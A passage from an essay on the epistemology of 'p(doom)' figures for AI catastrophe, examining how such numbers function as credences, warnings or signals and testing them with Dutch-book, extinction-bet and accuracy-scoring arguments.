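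The writer immediately grants that 100% isn't a valid probability, and feels much less doomed after allowing for what they don't know. The probability axioms permit a credence of 1, but later evidence couldn't change it, just as it couldn't change Prakash Narayanan's 0%. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as credences and revise them on evidence, avoid that kind of certainty about the future. The 100% is better understood as a tally of attempts at a good story, all of which have failed so far.

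The tally's effect on an average depends on the method. If the tally gives 100% and nine other people say 10%, the simple average of all ten is 19%. Averaging the odds instead gives 100% whatever the other nine say, because the odds of a certainty are infinite. One reader also objected that he based his outside view on comparable cases rather than other people's opinions. His examples included what happened when humans met Neanderthals, and the first governments that tried to train a standing army not to stage a coup. If he left those cases out, the average would lose evidence that perhaps nobody else had used. The writer admitted being sloppy on this point, but still wanted people to keep the two kinds of view separate.

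Robins published both kinds of figure. In 2025 he took eleven claims that Liron Shapira uses on Doom Debates to sort his opponents, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "unaligned ASI will spare us" (AGI is AI about as capable as people, and ASI is superintelligence). The idea is that anyone who doubts doom must accept at least one of them. Robins estimated how likely each claim was and, by multiplying, arrived at an inside-view probability of doom of 37.5%. He thought this was far too high, so he lowered it to 3.38% because people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, forecasters with excellent records gave much lower figures, and the AI developers and officials who know most did not seem alarmed.

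The two figures answer different questions. The 37.5% is what follows if his analysis of the eleven claims is sound, and the 3.38% is how likely he thought doom was. We can treat the first as conditional on his analysis and apply the third test:

0.0338 ≥ P(analysis is sound) × 0.375

The figures are coherent as long as he gives his own analysis no more than about a 9% chance of being sound, which is low for eleven carefully argued steps. A reader pointed out that, with those adjustments, the final figure had to fall between 0% and 9%, whatever the inside view had been.

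A year later Robins agreed that the adjustments had been a mistake. He dropped two of them and kept the one for the forecasters, whose median estimate in a 2026 survey was 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. He gave them 60% of the weight and his new inside view, 42.22%, the other 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

Robins's overall figure rose fivefold, while his inside view rose by less than five points. Anyone averaging his view with the forecasters' should use the 42.22% inside view, because the 17.42% overall figure already includes theirs.

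### The risk if nobody acts

Another reader of the LessWrong post suggested that what people call their p(doom) is often the chance of doom *given inaction*. An invented speaker shows how much difference this can make. He thinks that AI has an 80% chance of killing everyone if developers race ahead and a 5% chance if governments slow them down, and he is 90% sure that governments will. His overall figure is:

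P(doom) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

The speaker could honestly say 80% or 12.5%. A listener who hears 80% without its condition will think the speaker is more than six times as worried as a listener who hears 12.5% will.

The LessWrong writer has met people who give a low figure because they think that charging ahead would be extremely dangerous and that humanity isn't stupid enough to do it. Listeners may conclude that there is nothing to worry about, but the figure is low only because these speakers expect people to worry enough not to charge ahead.

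A figure's meaning also depends on whose inaction the speaker has in mind. One commenter estimated that the gap between the best and worst choices he could make would probably change p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. For most people, then, the chance of doom "if I do nothing" is practically the same as the overall chance of doom, while the chance "if nobody does anything" can be much higher. The writer replied that people's choices are more entangled than they look, since companies and countries consist of people deciding what to say and do. That may be right about people's influence, but it doesn't change how little one person's choice shifts the probability.

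### Warnings, badges and exaggerations

A doctor might tell a patient that he has a 30% chance of a stroke if he keeps smoking, both to warn him and because she believes the figure. Warnings often include a condition like this one, because the speaker hopes the listener will prevent the outcome.

Other warnings use numbers that nobody takes for a credence. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets nearer to midnight when its experts think catastrophe has come closer. A commenter in a discussion of p(doom) argued that the clock worked because everyone understood it as a call for politicians to reverse course, not because anyone accepted it as a probability. Nobody would complain that "ninety seconds to midnight" doesn't fit with the scientists' views on when a war might start. Using a percentage this way, as the mother did when she shouted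 "ninety percent" up the tree, is riskier because people also use percentages to state what they believe.

A speaker can also give a figure to show membership in a group. One writer who wants AI safety advocates to drop the term p(doom) calls it a shibboleth, a word that marks a person as belonging to a group. He says that many people have begun to use a high figure as a signal to others in the group, and mentions a Twitter joke that anyone whose figure is too low will lose access to the "cuddle pile" of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. This is one participant's impression, and he couldn't find the joke again. People in a group that thinks the risk is small can use "basically zero" in the same way.

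Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes an online debate that has begun to turn tribal, with people calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". He surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he wrote to, and they fell roughly into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that they can't. Those who thought that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI also tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks. We'd expect this pattern if people adopt the opinions of their side, but also if they reason sensibly from the first belief to the second, so it doesn't show that anyone gave an opinion to signal which side they were on.

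A speaker who exaggerates wants listeners to notice that the figure is too high. An engineer might say over dinner that there is a 110% chance of the new model causing trouble. The figure breaks the first axiom, but nobody at the table minds, because they all know that 110% can't be a credence. "Ninety-five percent", said in the same tone of voice, could be the same joke or a credence. Yalcin uses *conversational tone* for the attitude that everyone in a conversation knows they are supposed to take to what they presuppose, such as belief, supposition or pretence. Someone who reads "engineer says 95%" in a newspaper the next day doesn't know the conversational tone, as the people at dinner did.

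Open exaggeration like this isn't lying. The engineer would be lying if she hoped the others would believe she was 95% confident when she wasn't, and the figure would then be a false claim about her credence.

### Figures near 0% and near 100%

Shapira defended the figures in a reply to the LessWrong post. He wrote that if nearly everyone put the chance of extinction between 10% and 90%, it would be a waste to argue over 30% or 70%, but more than a third of his guests put it outside that range. A guest's figure may give him only about one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. It tells him whether the guest is inside the range or very confident one way or the other, and he considers that important. His estimate of about one bit is right, since a question that a third of people answer one way and two thirds the other yields 0.92 of a bit.

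Shapira's best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball, in which Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Shapira thinks these figures explain most of their disagreement about policy. Both figures are outside the 10–90% range, however, so the one bit as he defines it does not distinguish them, and he has to know which end of the range each is at as well. The figures also may not explain the policy views. A person who distrusts regulation for other reasons might find arguments for a low figure more convincing, and a person who favours it might be drawn to a high one.

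Extreme figures invite the suspicion that the speaker doesn't believe them. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, that the probability is effectively zero. The size of a figure is poor evidence of insincerity, because moderate probabilities for each of several steps can multiply to an extreme result. Suppose doom requires eleven things to go wrong, and each has a 53% chance if the earlier ones have gone wrong. The probability of doom is then just under 0.1%, like Ball's figure. If survival instead requires eleven things to go right, each with a 66% chance if the earlier ones have gone right, survival has a 1% chance and doom has 99%. Either speaker could sincerely believe the result without being very confident about any of the steps. A sceptic should ask both speakers why there are eleven steps and why every step lowers the probability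 of the same outcome.

A speaker's definition of doom can also push a figure to the end of the scale. The LessWrong writer has met people who think AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity but give a p(doom) of about 0%, because they expect it to keep a few thousand people alive for science or for trade with aliens. Few listeners would guess that from the number. Reporters have given Yampolskiy's figure as both 99% and 99.99%, a difference that ordinary rounding would not explain. If he was speaking loosely and meant that doom is practically certain, either figure would do. He may also have had different outcomes or periods in mind.

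Low and high estimates of AI risk both have poor track records. The forecasters on whom Robins relies gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July of that year. A forecast of 50% would have given that result about 22 times as much probability. This is only one case, but it bears on how far to trust the same forecasters' 0.88% figure. On the high side, people have predicted the end of the world many times and it hasn't ended. Robins no longer counts this against AI risk, partly because most of the earlier prophets knew little science and partly because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

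Incentives are no better a guide to whether a speaker believes a figure. A commenter sceptical of high figures pointed out that people who predict doom don't expect to be around if they are right, and are asking for money now. People who sell AI have an incentive to give a low figure, but people in either group may believe what they say.

### Doing several of these at once

In the LessWrong writer's most useful example, he tells his wife that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. She may reasonably take this as a sign that he doesn't believe in the marriage and answer with 14%, which makes him more pessimistic in turn. His 8% is a signal, and it could also be his honest credence. It works as a signal because she takes it for his credence, and it wouldn't hurt her if she thought he was joking.

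A p(doom) can be both a credence and a signal, so it is often a mistake to ask which one it was. When the head of an AI company says that rival companies probably won't slow down, he may believe it, and his rivals may also infer that he doesn't intend to slow down himself. A speaker's motive for stating a figure doesn't settle whether the speaker has a credence of that size.

Motives can also affect the credence itself. For example, a student might join a group whose members mostly say 30%, say 30% to fit in, and come to hold it as her credence after a year of hearing the group's arguments. A speaker who has several honest figures also has to choose which one to give. If his inside view is 40% and his overall credence is 15%, he might give an audience the 40% to get their attention. He is then warning them with a real part of his reasoning, but they will probably take the figure for his credence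 unless he tells them which it is.

| What the speaker is doing | Example | Does the figure claim to be a credence? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a credence | "My P(doom) is 3.38%" | Yes, as a statement about the speaker |
| Voicing a credence | "There is a 3% chance that AI kills everyone" | Yes, though on the expressivist view it describes nothing |
| Speaking loosely | "Fifty-fifty", from someone nearer 40% | Yes, a credence of roughly that size |
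| Giving a partial view to average | The LessWrong writer's 100% | No, only to be what the speaker's own reasoning yields before other adjustments |
| Giving the risk if nobody acts | "80%, if developers race ahead" | Yes, a conditional credence |
| Warning | The doctor's 30%; the mother's 90% | The doctor's does; the mother's doesn't |
| Showing allegiance | A high or low figure that marks the speaker's camp | Not by itself, but the speaker may also believe it |
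| Exaggerating to make a point | "A 110% chance" of trouble | No, and the speaker expects listeners to see that |

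## The Dutch-book argument and the figures it reaches

A probability can serve as a betting price. If a person's figure for rain is 35%, a bet that pays $1 if it rains is worth 35 cents to her, and she should be as willing to sell it at that price as to buy it. The Dutch-book argument starts with a theorem about betting prices and ends with a conclusion about credences, and whether it applies to a particular p(doom) depends on the steps in between.

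### The theorem and its converse

According to the Dutch-book theorem, if someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses her money whatever happens. Suppose she gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't, so she spends $1.20 to get $1 back. If her figures were 0.4 and 0.4, a bettor would buy both bets from her, and she would collect 80 cents and pay out $1. The engineer who said over dinner that there was a 110% chance of trouble would lose money on a single bet, because she would pay $1.10 for a bet that pays at most $1.

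The converse theorem is that if a person's prices are coherent, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Kemeny and Lehman proved it independently in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each bet's average result, weighted by the person's own coherent probabilities, is zero because the price equals the probability times the payout. The average for a set of bets is the sum of the individual averages, so it is also zero, whereas a set that lost in every outcome would have an average below zero.

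The Dutch-book argument gives people a reason to be coherent only if the converse also holds, meaning that people with coherent probabilities can avoid a guaranteed loss. In a survey of Dutch-book arguments, the philosopher Alan Hájek jokes that people who break the rules of probability will eventually die. That is no reason to keep the rules, because people who keep them die too.

### A book against the hypothetical speaker

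The hypothetical speaker gave 50% to A (human-level AI by 2035), 10% to D (an AI catastrophe by 2050), and 40% to D given A. We assume for now that the catastrophe leaves people alive to settle their bets.

Applying the Dutch-book argument to her 40% requires a conditional bet, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced. A conditional bet on D given A pays $1 if both happen and nothing if A happens without D. If A does not happen, the seller refunds the price.

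A bettor who knows her three figures, and nothing about AI that she doesn't know, proposes three deals. She buys the conditional bet for 40 cents. She buys a bet that pays 40 cents if A happens, for 20 cents. And she sells him a bet that pays $1 if D happens, for 10 cents. Each deal is fair by her own figures. Her gains and losses, in dollars, are:

| Outcome | Conditional bet (bought) | Bet on A (bought) | Bet on D (sold) | Total |
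|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| A without D | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| D without A | 0 | −0.20 | −0.90 | −1.10 |

The two bets she bought amount to a single ticket. If A happens, the 40 cents she wins on A covers the price of the conditional bet, and if A doesn't happen, she gets that price back. Either way, she has in effect paid 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A and D both happen. She has also sold, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if D happens, with or without A. Whenever she collects $1 she also owes $1, so she loses at least 10 cents whatever happens.

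If she raised her overall figure to 20%, the same bets would break even in the first three outcomes and cost her $1 in the fourth. Hájek calls this a semi-Dutch book, a set of bets that can lose but can't win. She could reply that she is certain the fourth outcome won't happen, as her figures now imply. At 25% the bets would be an ordinary fair gamble, in which she would gain 5 cents in each of the first three outcomes and lose 95 cents in the fourth, to which she would now give a 5% chance.

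A bettor who can trade on two occasions can also exploit someone who fails the fourth test, on how credences change over time. The person in the earlier example gives rain 15%, although she expects tonight's forecast to move her to 50% or 10% with equal chances. This morning the bettor pays her 15 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. He also sells her, for 20 cents, a bet that pays 40 cents if the forecast predicts rain. Tonight he sells the first bet back to her at her new price, which is 50 or 10 cents. If the forecast predicts rain, she loses 35 cents on the rain bet and gains 20 on the forecast bet. If it predicts clear skies, she gains 5 cents on the rain bet and loses 20 on the forecast bet. Either way, she loses 15 cents overall.

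This second kind of book is weaker evidence that she is irrational. Hájek reports David Christensen's point that a bettor could also make a book against a husband and wife who disagree, though neither need be irrational. A person's credences this morning and tonight may be like the couple's, in that they can differ without irrationality.

### What the argument assumes

*On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) sets out the argument in three premises. The first, Ramsey's Thesis, links credences to the prices a person should pay for bets. The second is the theorem. The third, the Domination Thesis, is that credences are irrational if they require someone to choose an option that is worse than another whatever happens, as taking the three bets is worse than refusing them all. Only the theorem is mathematics, and applying the other two premises to a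 stated p(doom) takes four assumptions.

One assumption of the Dutch-book argument is that the figure is a standing offer to bet, but someone who says "10%" on a podcast has not offered to trade at any price. Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) describes a person who announces his prices and commits himself to bets of any size at those prices, after which a "cunning bettor" chooses the bets. The bettor needs to choose the sizes. If he had sold the hypothetical speaker a bet on A that paid $1, at her price of 50 cents, instead of one that paid 40 cents, she would have come out 20 cents ahead if both A and D happened. She must also buy and sell at the same price. A more careful speaker might pay only 30 cents for the conditional bet and 40 cents on the dollar for A, and sell D for no less than 15 cents. The ticket on A and D would then cost her 12 cents, she would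 sell the ticket on D for 15, and the bettor would have no sure profit.

The argument also assumes that a person's prices match her credences. Hájek gives the example of someone who needs a dollar for the bus home and gambles at bad odds to get it. Her price is high because she wants to get home, not because she is confident of winning. A campaigner might likewise overpay for a bet on catastrophe because the publicity is worth more to her than the money.

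Another problem is that the price a person should pay for a conditional bet can differ from their conditional probability. Hájek gives the example of a person who thinks that if the CIA were spying on him, he would probably never know. He should still pay a lot for a bet that he will know, given that he is being spied on, because the bet only goes ahead once he has found out. Similarly, a person might think that people would probably never notice a takeover by a deceptive AI, and still pay nearly a dollar for a one-dollar bet that they will notice, given a takeover.

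The argument also assumes that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth separately. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so a bet on Labour would make him less confident about her mood. Two bets that each look good can therefore look bad together. The hypothetical speaker might also object that she would see the loss and refuse if shown all three bets at once, but that would not explain why she found each of them fair.

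The fourth assumption is that money is worth the same to her in every outcome. Suppose the speaker has coherent credences of 50%, 40% and 20%, but a dollar would be worth only half as much to her after a catastrophe. Her fair price for a $1 bet on D would then be about 11 cents instead of 20. Winning would bring her 89 cents of profit, worth only about 44 cents to her, and a one-in-five chance of that balances a four-in-five chance of losing 11 cents. Similarly, she would pay 25 cents for the conditional bet and about 44 cents for a $1 bet on A. These prices are coherent (0.44 × 0.25 is about 0.11), but each is lower than the matching credence. A bettor who knew only her prices would conclude that she was much less worried than she is.

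### Offers and sincerity

Hájek notes that the bookmaker at a racetrack posts the odds. In the Dutch-book argument, the speaker takes that role, and the "bookie" is an outsider who exploits the speaker's odds.

Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on AI and posts the prices 50, 40 and 10 because they attract customers. His own credences are coherent, and he may even think all talk of catastrophe is nonsense, but the cunning bettor can still take 10 cents from him for every dollar staked on D. A researcher who sincerely holds the same three figures as credences but never bets cannot lose money this way. Whether a person can depends on the bets she offers, not on whether she believes her figures.

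A credence can also be reasonable even if betting at it guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has to post odds on a claim that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but doesn't know which. The claim might be that some enormous number is prime. Her honest price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true might be 50 cents, but someone who can do the calculation will then win 50 cents from her for certain. If she posts 0 or $1 instead, she may be right and lose nothing. Her best price is therefore not her credence, and a credence of 0.5 may still reflect her evidence better than 0 or 1.

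As a warning about losing money, then, the argument applies to the bookmaker but not to the researcher. It is also a weak warning, because few people expect to meet a cunning bettor, and anyone who meets one can decline to bet. Hájek compares heeding it to avoiding Venice because one could die a painful death there.

Armendt replies that the bets dramatize an existing flaw. The flaw, which he calls divided-mind inconsistency, is giving the same thing two different values at once and letting both guide one's choices. The hypothetical speaker's first two figures imply that the ticket on A and D is worth 20 cents to her. Her third implies that it is worth no more than 10, because the wider ticket is worth 10. The cunning bettor only sells her something at her high price and buys it back, or something better, at her low one. Armendt adds that the flaw may be minor and that it lies in a person's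 judgements, so the person need not be foolish.

On this account, the criticism applies to figures that guide choices. The mother who shouted "ninety percent" up the tree went back to her book, so the 90% guided nothing she did beyond the shouting. A campaigner who said 40% in speeches but used 10% for every decision would not have a divided mind either, though her audience might object for other reasons. But if she gives away her savings because of the 40% and pays into a pension because of the 10%, she is acting on two different probabilities for the same risk, even if she has never placed a bet and calls the 40% a slogan.

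### Christensen's version without bets

Christensen thinks that Armendt's account still puts the flaw in the wrong place. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, he asks us to imagine beings who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. One of them is more confident that it will rain than that it will either rain or snow. Its beliefs are clearly flawed, but the flaw can't be that it values bets inconsistently, because it doesn't value anything.

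His alternative has three steps. First, a credence "sanctions as fair" certain bets. Someone with a credence of 2/3 in a claim should, other things equal, regard it as fair to bet $200 on it against a bookmaker's $100. She need not take the bet, since she may dislike risk or need the $200. Second, there is something wrong with a set of odds if someone could work out from the odds alone how to make one side lose for certain. Third, there is something wrong with a person's credences if they sanction all of those odds as fair.

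This version applies even to the researcher who never bets. Her three credences imply that three bets are fair, but together those bets lose whatever happens, so her credences are at fault even though she loses no money. The argument applies to her only because she actually has those credences. Suppose the mother's actual credence in a broken arm is 5%. She would then consider 5 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the arm is broken, whatever figure she shouted. A critic could still use her shouted 90% to construct a set of losing bets, but this would show nothing about her credences, because she would regard most of those bets as absurd.

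| The speaker's figures | Can a bettor take the speaker's money? | Does Christensen's version find fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Credences, offered as prices | Yes | Yes |
| Credences, with no offer to bet | No | Yes |
| Given only to express concern, but offered as prices | Yes | No |
| Given only to express concern, with no offer to bet | No | No |

The table assumes that the stated figures are incoherent and that the speaker has no other incoherent credences. It also shows how to handle less clear-cut figures, by finding the credence behind the number and working out which bets it makes fair. If a speaker says "fifty-fifty" loosely but has a credence nearer 40%, the fair bet depends on the 40%. For someone who gives 80% "if developers race ahead", 80 cents is a fair price for a conditional bet that pays $1, with a refund if they don't race ahead. Liam Robins's inside view of 42.22% doesn't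 make 42 cents a fair price for such a bet on doom, because his overall credence was 17.42%, so only the overall figure has to cohere with his other credences.

Hájek reports that Susan Vineberg criticizes Christensen's version of the argument. She argues that "sanctioning as fair" is vague, and that attempts to make it precise bring back the preferences Christensen wanted to do without. Christensen doesn't claim to have a knock-down proof. He thinks the argument supports coherence by showing that it fits intuitions about fair odds that people have before they learn any probability theory. Even if Vineberg is right, the argument would still not apply to figures given only to express concern, since they are neither preferences nor credences.

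### Certain gains and the size of the loss

Hájek objects that incoherent prices can also guarantee a gain against some opponents, because if one side of a set of bets loses whatever happens, the other side wins whatever happens. If the bettor had bought what he sold and sold what he bought, the hypothetical speaker would have gained 10 cents in three outcomes and $1.10 in the fourth. Hájek calls this mirror-image argument a "Czech Book", and it seems to recommend incoherence as strongly as the Dutch book condemns it.

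His repair is to suppose that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent people can then make guaranteed gains too. Someone who gives heads and tails 50% each will buy a $1 bet on each for 40 cents apiece, and so gain 20 cents however the coin lands. But only incoherent people will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.

The size of the certain loss can also measure how incoherent someone is. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel uses measures of this kind to explain why it is better to be slightly incoherent than very incoherent. One of them is the largest loss a bettor can guarantee, divided by the total stakes. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek gives the example of Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. A bettor buys two $1 bets from him, one on heads and one on tails, for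 20 cents each. Joshua collects 40 cents and pays out $1, so he loses 60 cents on $2 of stakes, which gives a measure of 0.3.

The hypothetical speaker loses at least 10 cents on stakes of $2.40. The ratio is about 0.04, the highest possible for any sizes of her three bets. If she raised her overall figure from 10% to 15%, this measure would halve. A critic can use it to show how incoherent a set of figures is, as well as whether it is incoherent.

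Konek objects that a smaller certain loss doesn't mean that the credences are a better guide to action. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. The closest coherent credences to his own are 0.5 and 0.5, and moving to them would reduce his certain loss to zero. Suppose he then has to choose between option F, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and option G, which costs him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With his old credence of 0.2 in heads he would choose G, which by the coin's real chances is worth 4.6 on average. With the new credence of 0.5 he would choose F, which is worth only 3.8, so becoming coherent has led him to a worse choice. He should instead keep the 0.2 for heads and move tails to 0.8.

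The hypothetical speaker could make the same mistake by cutting her timeline figure from 50% to 25%. Her figures would then be coherent, but if the timeline was the figure she had the best evidence for, they would reflect her evidence less well.

Even the best version of the argument may not establish probabilism. In an abstract for the AAP Conference (2026), a meeting of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, the speaker claims to have a version that avoids the problems of earlier ones, but argues that it also fails, though it still supports a weaker, substantive conclusion. The abstract omits the reasoning, so it is not much evidence. If the speaker is right, a critic of somebody's credences will need other grounds, such as the accuracy argument. The theorem would still hold, and a bookmaker who posted 50, 40 and 10 would still lose money.

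### Bets on extinction

Money has no value to anyone after human extinction, so a bet on extinction is worthless to the buyer. Someone who gives extinction a 90% chance and someone who gives it 1% should both pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if everyone dies, and both should be glad to sell one for a penny. Since their prices are the same, nobody can infer their credences from how they would bet.

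This also defeats the Dutch book against the hypothetical speaker. If D is extinction, she will pay nothing for either the conditional bet or a bet on D, and those prices are consistent. Even someone with very incoherent credences about extinction could therefore trade without exposing herself to a Dutch book.

One way round the problem is to pay the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will kill everyone (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, so that Yudkowsky could spend it before the world ended if he was right. Yudkowsky or his heirs will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human aims has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

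The bet is on extinction, not on doom in a wider sense. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface in 2030, even if an AI is in charge of them. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

The chance of extinction by 2030 that Yudkowsky's bet implies depends on interest rates. If interest is ignored, it is at least 50%, because at 50% his expected repayment is $100, exactly what he received. But doubling $100 in thirteen years takes a real (above-inflation) interest rate of about 5.5%, and Caplan himself described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

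The calculation leaves even less for the probability to do. Let p be the chance of extinction by 2030 and r the real interest rate. Caplan can lend his $100 to Yudkowsky or put it in an ordinary investment, and neither is any use to him if the world ends. He should prefer the bet if:

200 × (1 − p) > 100 × (1 + r)¹³ × (1 − p)

The factor (1 − p) is on both sides and cancels, so the choice depends only on the interest rate. Caplan should therefore choose the same way whether he thinks extinction is impossible or 90% likely. The same goes for Yudkowsky if he can borrow from a bank, since the bank can't collect after extinction either. The economist Scott Sumner made this point in a comment under Caplan's post. He asked whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended, and he thought the bet was just a loan, apart from the publicity.

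The bet can reveal something about a person who can't borrow or save and is deciding whether to have $100 more to spend now in exchange for $200 less in 2030. Even then, the result depends on how impatient she is. Suppose she would value an inflation-adjusted dollar in 2030 as much as one now if the world were sure to survive. She should then accept only if she thinks the probability of extinction is above 50%. If she would want an extra 2% for each year of waiting, the threshold falls to about 35%, and at 4% it falls to about 17%. At 5.5%, she should accept even if she is certain that the world will survive.

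Yudkowsky commented that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, including one that the AI system AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan had won all of his. So he joked that he would use Caplan's talent for winning and his own for losing to save the world, and the terms required Caplan to mention this when he announced the bet. Real money was at stake, which people often treat as proof that somebody means a figure literally, but this bet was partly a joke.

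The second bet looks more revealing. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Greg Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Repaying double in less than four years means a real interest rate above 19%. Someone who could borrow $250 elsewhere at 10% would owe about $366 after four years, so Colbourn's terms would cost them about $134 more if the world survived.

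Someone may accept poor terms on a bet because other people will notice. In a discussion of his earlier bet on AI doom, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn wrote that the bet's "signalling value" would be higher against an opponent who wasn't already concerned about AI. Caplan, who scoffs at the idea that AI will kill everyone, is that kind of opponent. Colbourn may well have a high credence in extinction and want people to see that he is serious about it. But if he paid partly for attention, the price does not measure his credence.

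Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, as he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. The strength of this objection depends on the probability the pessimist gives. At 10% over ten years, roughly Evan Hubinger's figure, a ten-year loan still has a 90% chance of coming due. That is like cutting the yearly interest rate by about one percentage point, which is a poor reason to borrow massively. Someone who gives 90% to extinction within five years expects only a 10% chance of having to repay a five-year loan, so it is fair to ask why that person isn't borrowing. Even they have a reason for caution, since the debt would come due if humanity survives, which is the future they hope for.

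## The accuracy argument, and figures that measure concern

A bet on extinction is worthless to the buyer, so the price a person would pay for one doesn't show how likely she thinks extinction is. The accuracy argument avoids this problem because it involves no bets. If AI kills everyone by 2050, a credence of 0.9 in that outcome was closer to the truth than 0.1, even if nobody survives to check.

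### Penalties for the hypothetical speaker

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguments of this kind combine a rule from decision theory with a measure of how good a set of credences is. The rule is that nobody should choose an option if another would be better no matter what happens. The measure here is closeness to the truth, which philosophers usually express as a penalty, so lower numbers are better.

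The Brier penalty is the squared distance between a figure and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance has a penalty of 0.09 if it rains (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it stays dry (0.7 squared). The penalty for several figures is the sum of their individual penalties.

The hypothetical speaker's figures commit her to 20% for "A and D" (human-level AI by 2035 and an AI catastrophe by 2050) but only 10% for D. Suppose she replaces both the 20% and the 10% with 15%:

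| Outcome | Penalty for 20% and 10% | Penalty for 15% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 | 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.045 |
| A and D | 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 | 0.7225 + 0.7225 = 1.445 |
| D without A | 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 | 0.0225 + 0.7225 = 0.745 |

The new pair has the lower penalty in every row. She can work this out today, without learning anything about AI.

A graph shows why, with the figure for "A and D" on the horizontal axis and the figure for D on the vertical axis. The truth will be one of three points: (0, 0) if there is no catastrophe, (1, 1) if A and D both happen, and (0, 1) if D happens without A. The coherent pairs make up the triangle with those corners. Her pair, (0.2, 0.1), lies just outside it, and (0.15, 0.15) is the nearest point on its edge. Moving from a point outside a triangle to the nearest point of the triangle always brings you closer to all three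 corners.

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) prove the general result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. For any incoherent set of figures, some coherent set has a lower penalty whatever happens, and no such alternative exists for a coherent set. The second half plays the same role as the converse theorem in the Dutch-book argument. Bruno de Finetti began this line of work in 1974 with the Brier penalty, before Joyce's 1998 result.

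Any equal pair between about 14.9% and 15.8% would also beat the speaker's figures in every outcome, so the argument doesn't require her to say 15%. She could instead become coherent by raising her figure for D to 20% and leaving the rest alone. No other figures would then beat hers in every outcome, but the change wouldn't be a guaranteed improvement, because her penalty if no catastrophe happened would rise from 0.05 to 0.08.

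One can also score the three figures she stated, using de Finetti's treatment of conditional figures. Her 40% for D given A gets a penalty only if A happens, as with a conditional bet. Replacing 50%, 40% and 10% with 48%, 34% and 17% then lowers her total penalty in all four outcomes. The improvement is smallest if neither A nor D happens (0.2593 instead of 0.26) and largest if D happens without A (0.919 instead of 1.06).

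The researcher's penalties don't depend on whether she bets or is willing to. She doesn't need a track record either, because the Brier penalty compares her figure only with the event it is about. The Encyclopedia also describes arguments based on calibration, in which a credence of 0.2 is good if a fifth of the relevantly similar claims are true, but it is hard to say which claims are similar to "AI will kill everyone by 2050".

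The argument does require the figure to be an estimate, which is better the closer it is to the truth. The mother who shouted "ninety percent" up the tree wasn't giving an estimate. If her son climbed down and his arm was fine, her figure would incur a Brier penalty of 0.81 out of a maximum of 1, but she would have got what she wanted from it.

### The choice of penalty

The main objection to the argument is that its result depends on how we measure distance from the truth. Suppose we add the distances without squaring them. The speaker's total is then 0.3 if there is no catastrophe, 1.7 if A and D both happen, and 1.1 if D happens without A. For the 15% pair, the totals are 0.3, 1.7 and 1.0, so it does better only if D happens without A. No pair can do better than hers in all three outcomes, because its two figures would have to add up to less than 30% to beat hers if there is no catastrophe,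 and to more than 30% to beat hers if A and D both happen.

Plain distance, though, can give a better score to someone who rules out every possible future. Suppose a person thinks three futures equally likely: extinction, survival under the control of AI, and survival with people in charge. If she gives each of them 1/3, her distances add up to 4/3 whichever one comes about (2/3 for the future that happens and 1/3 for each of the others). If she gave all three 0%, the total would be only 1, which is a better score even though one of the three must happen.

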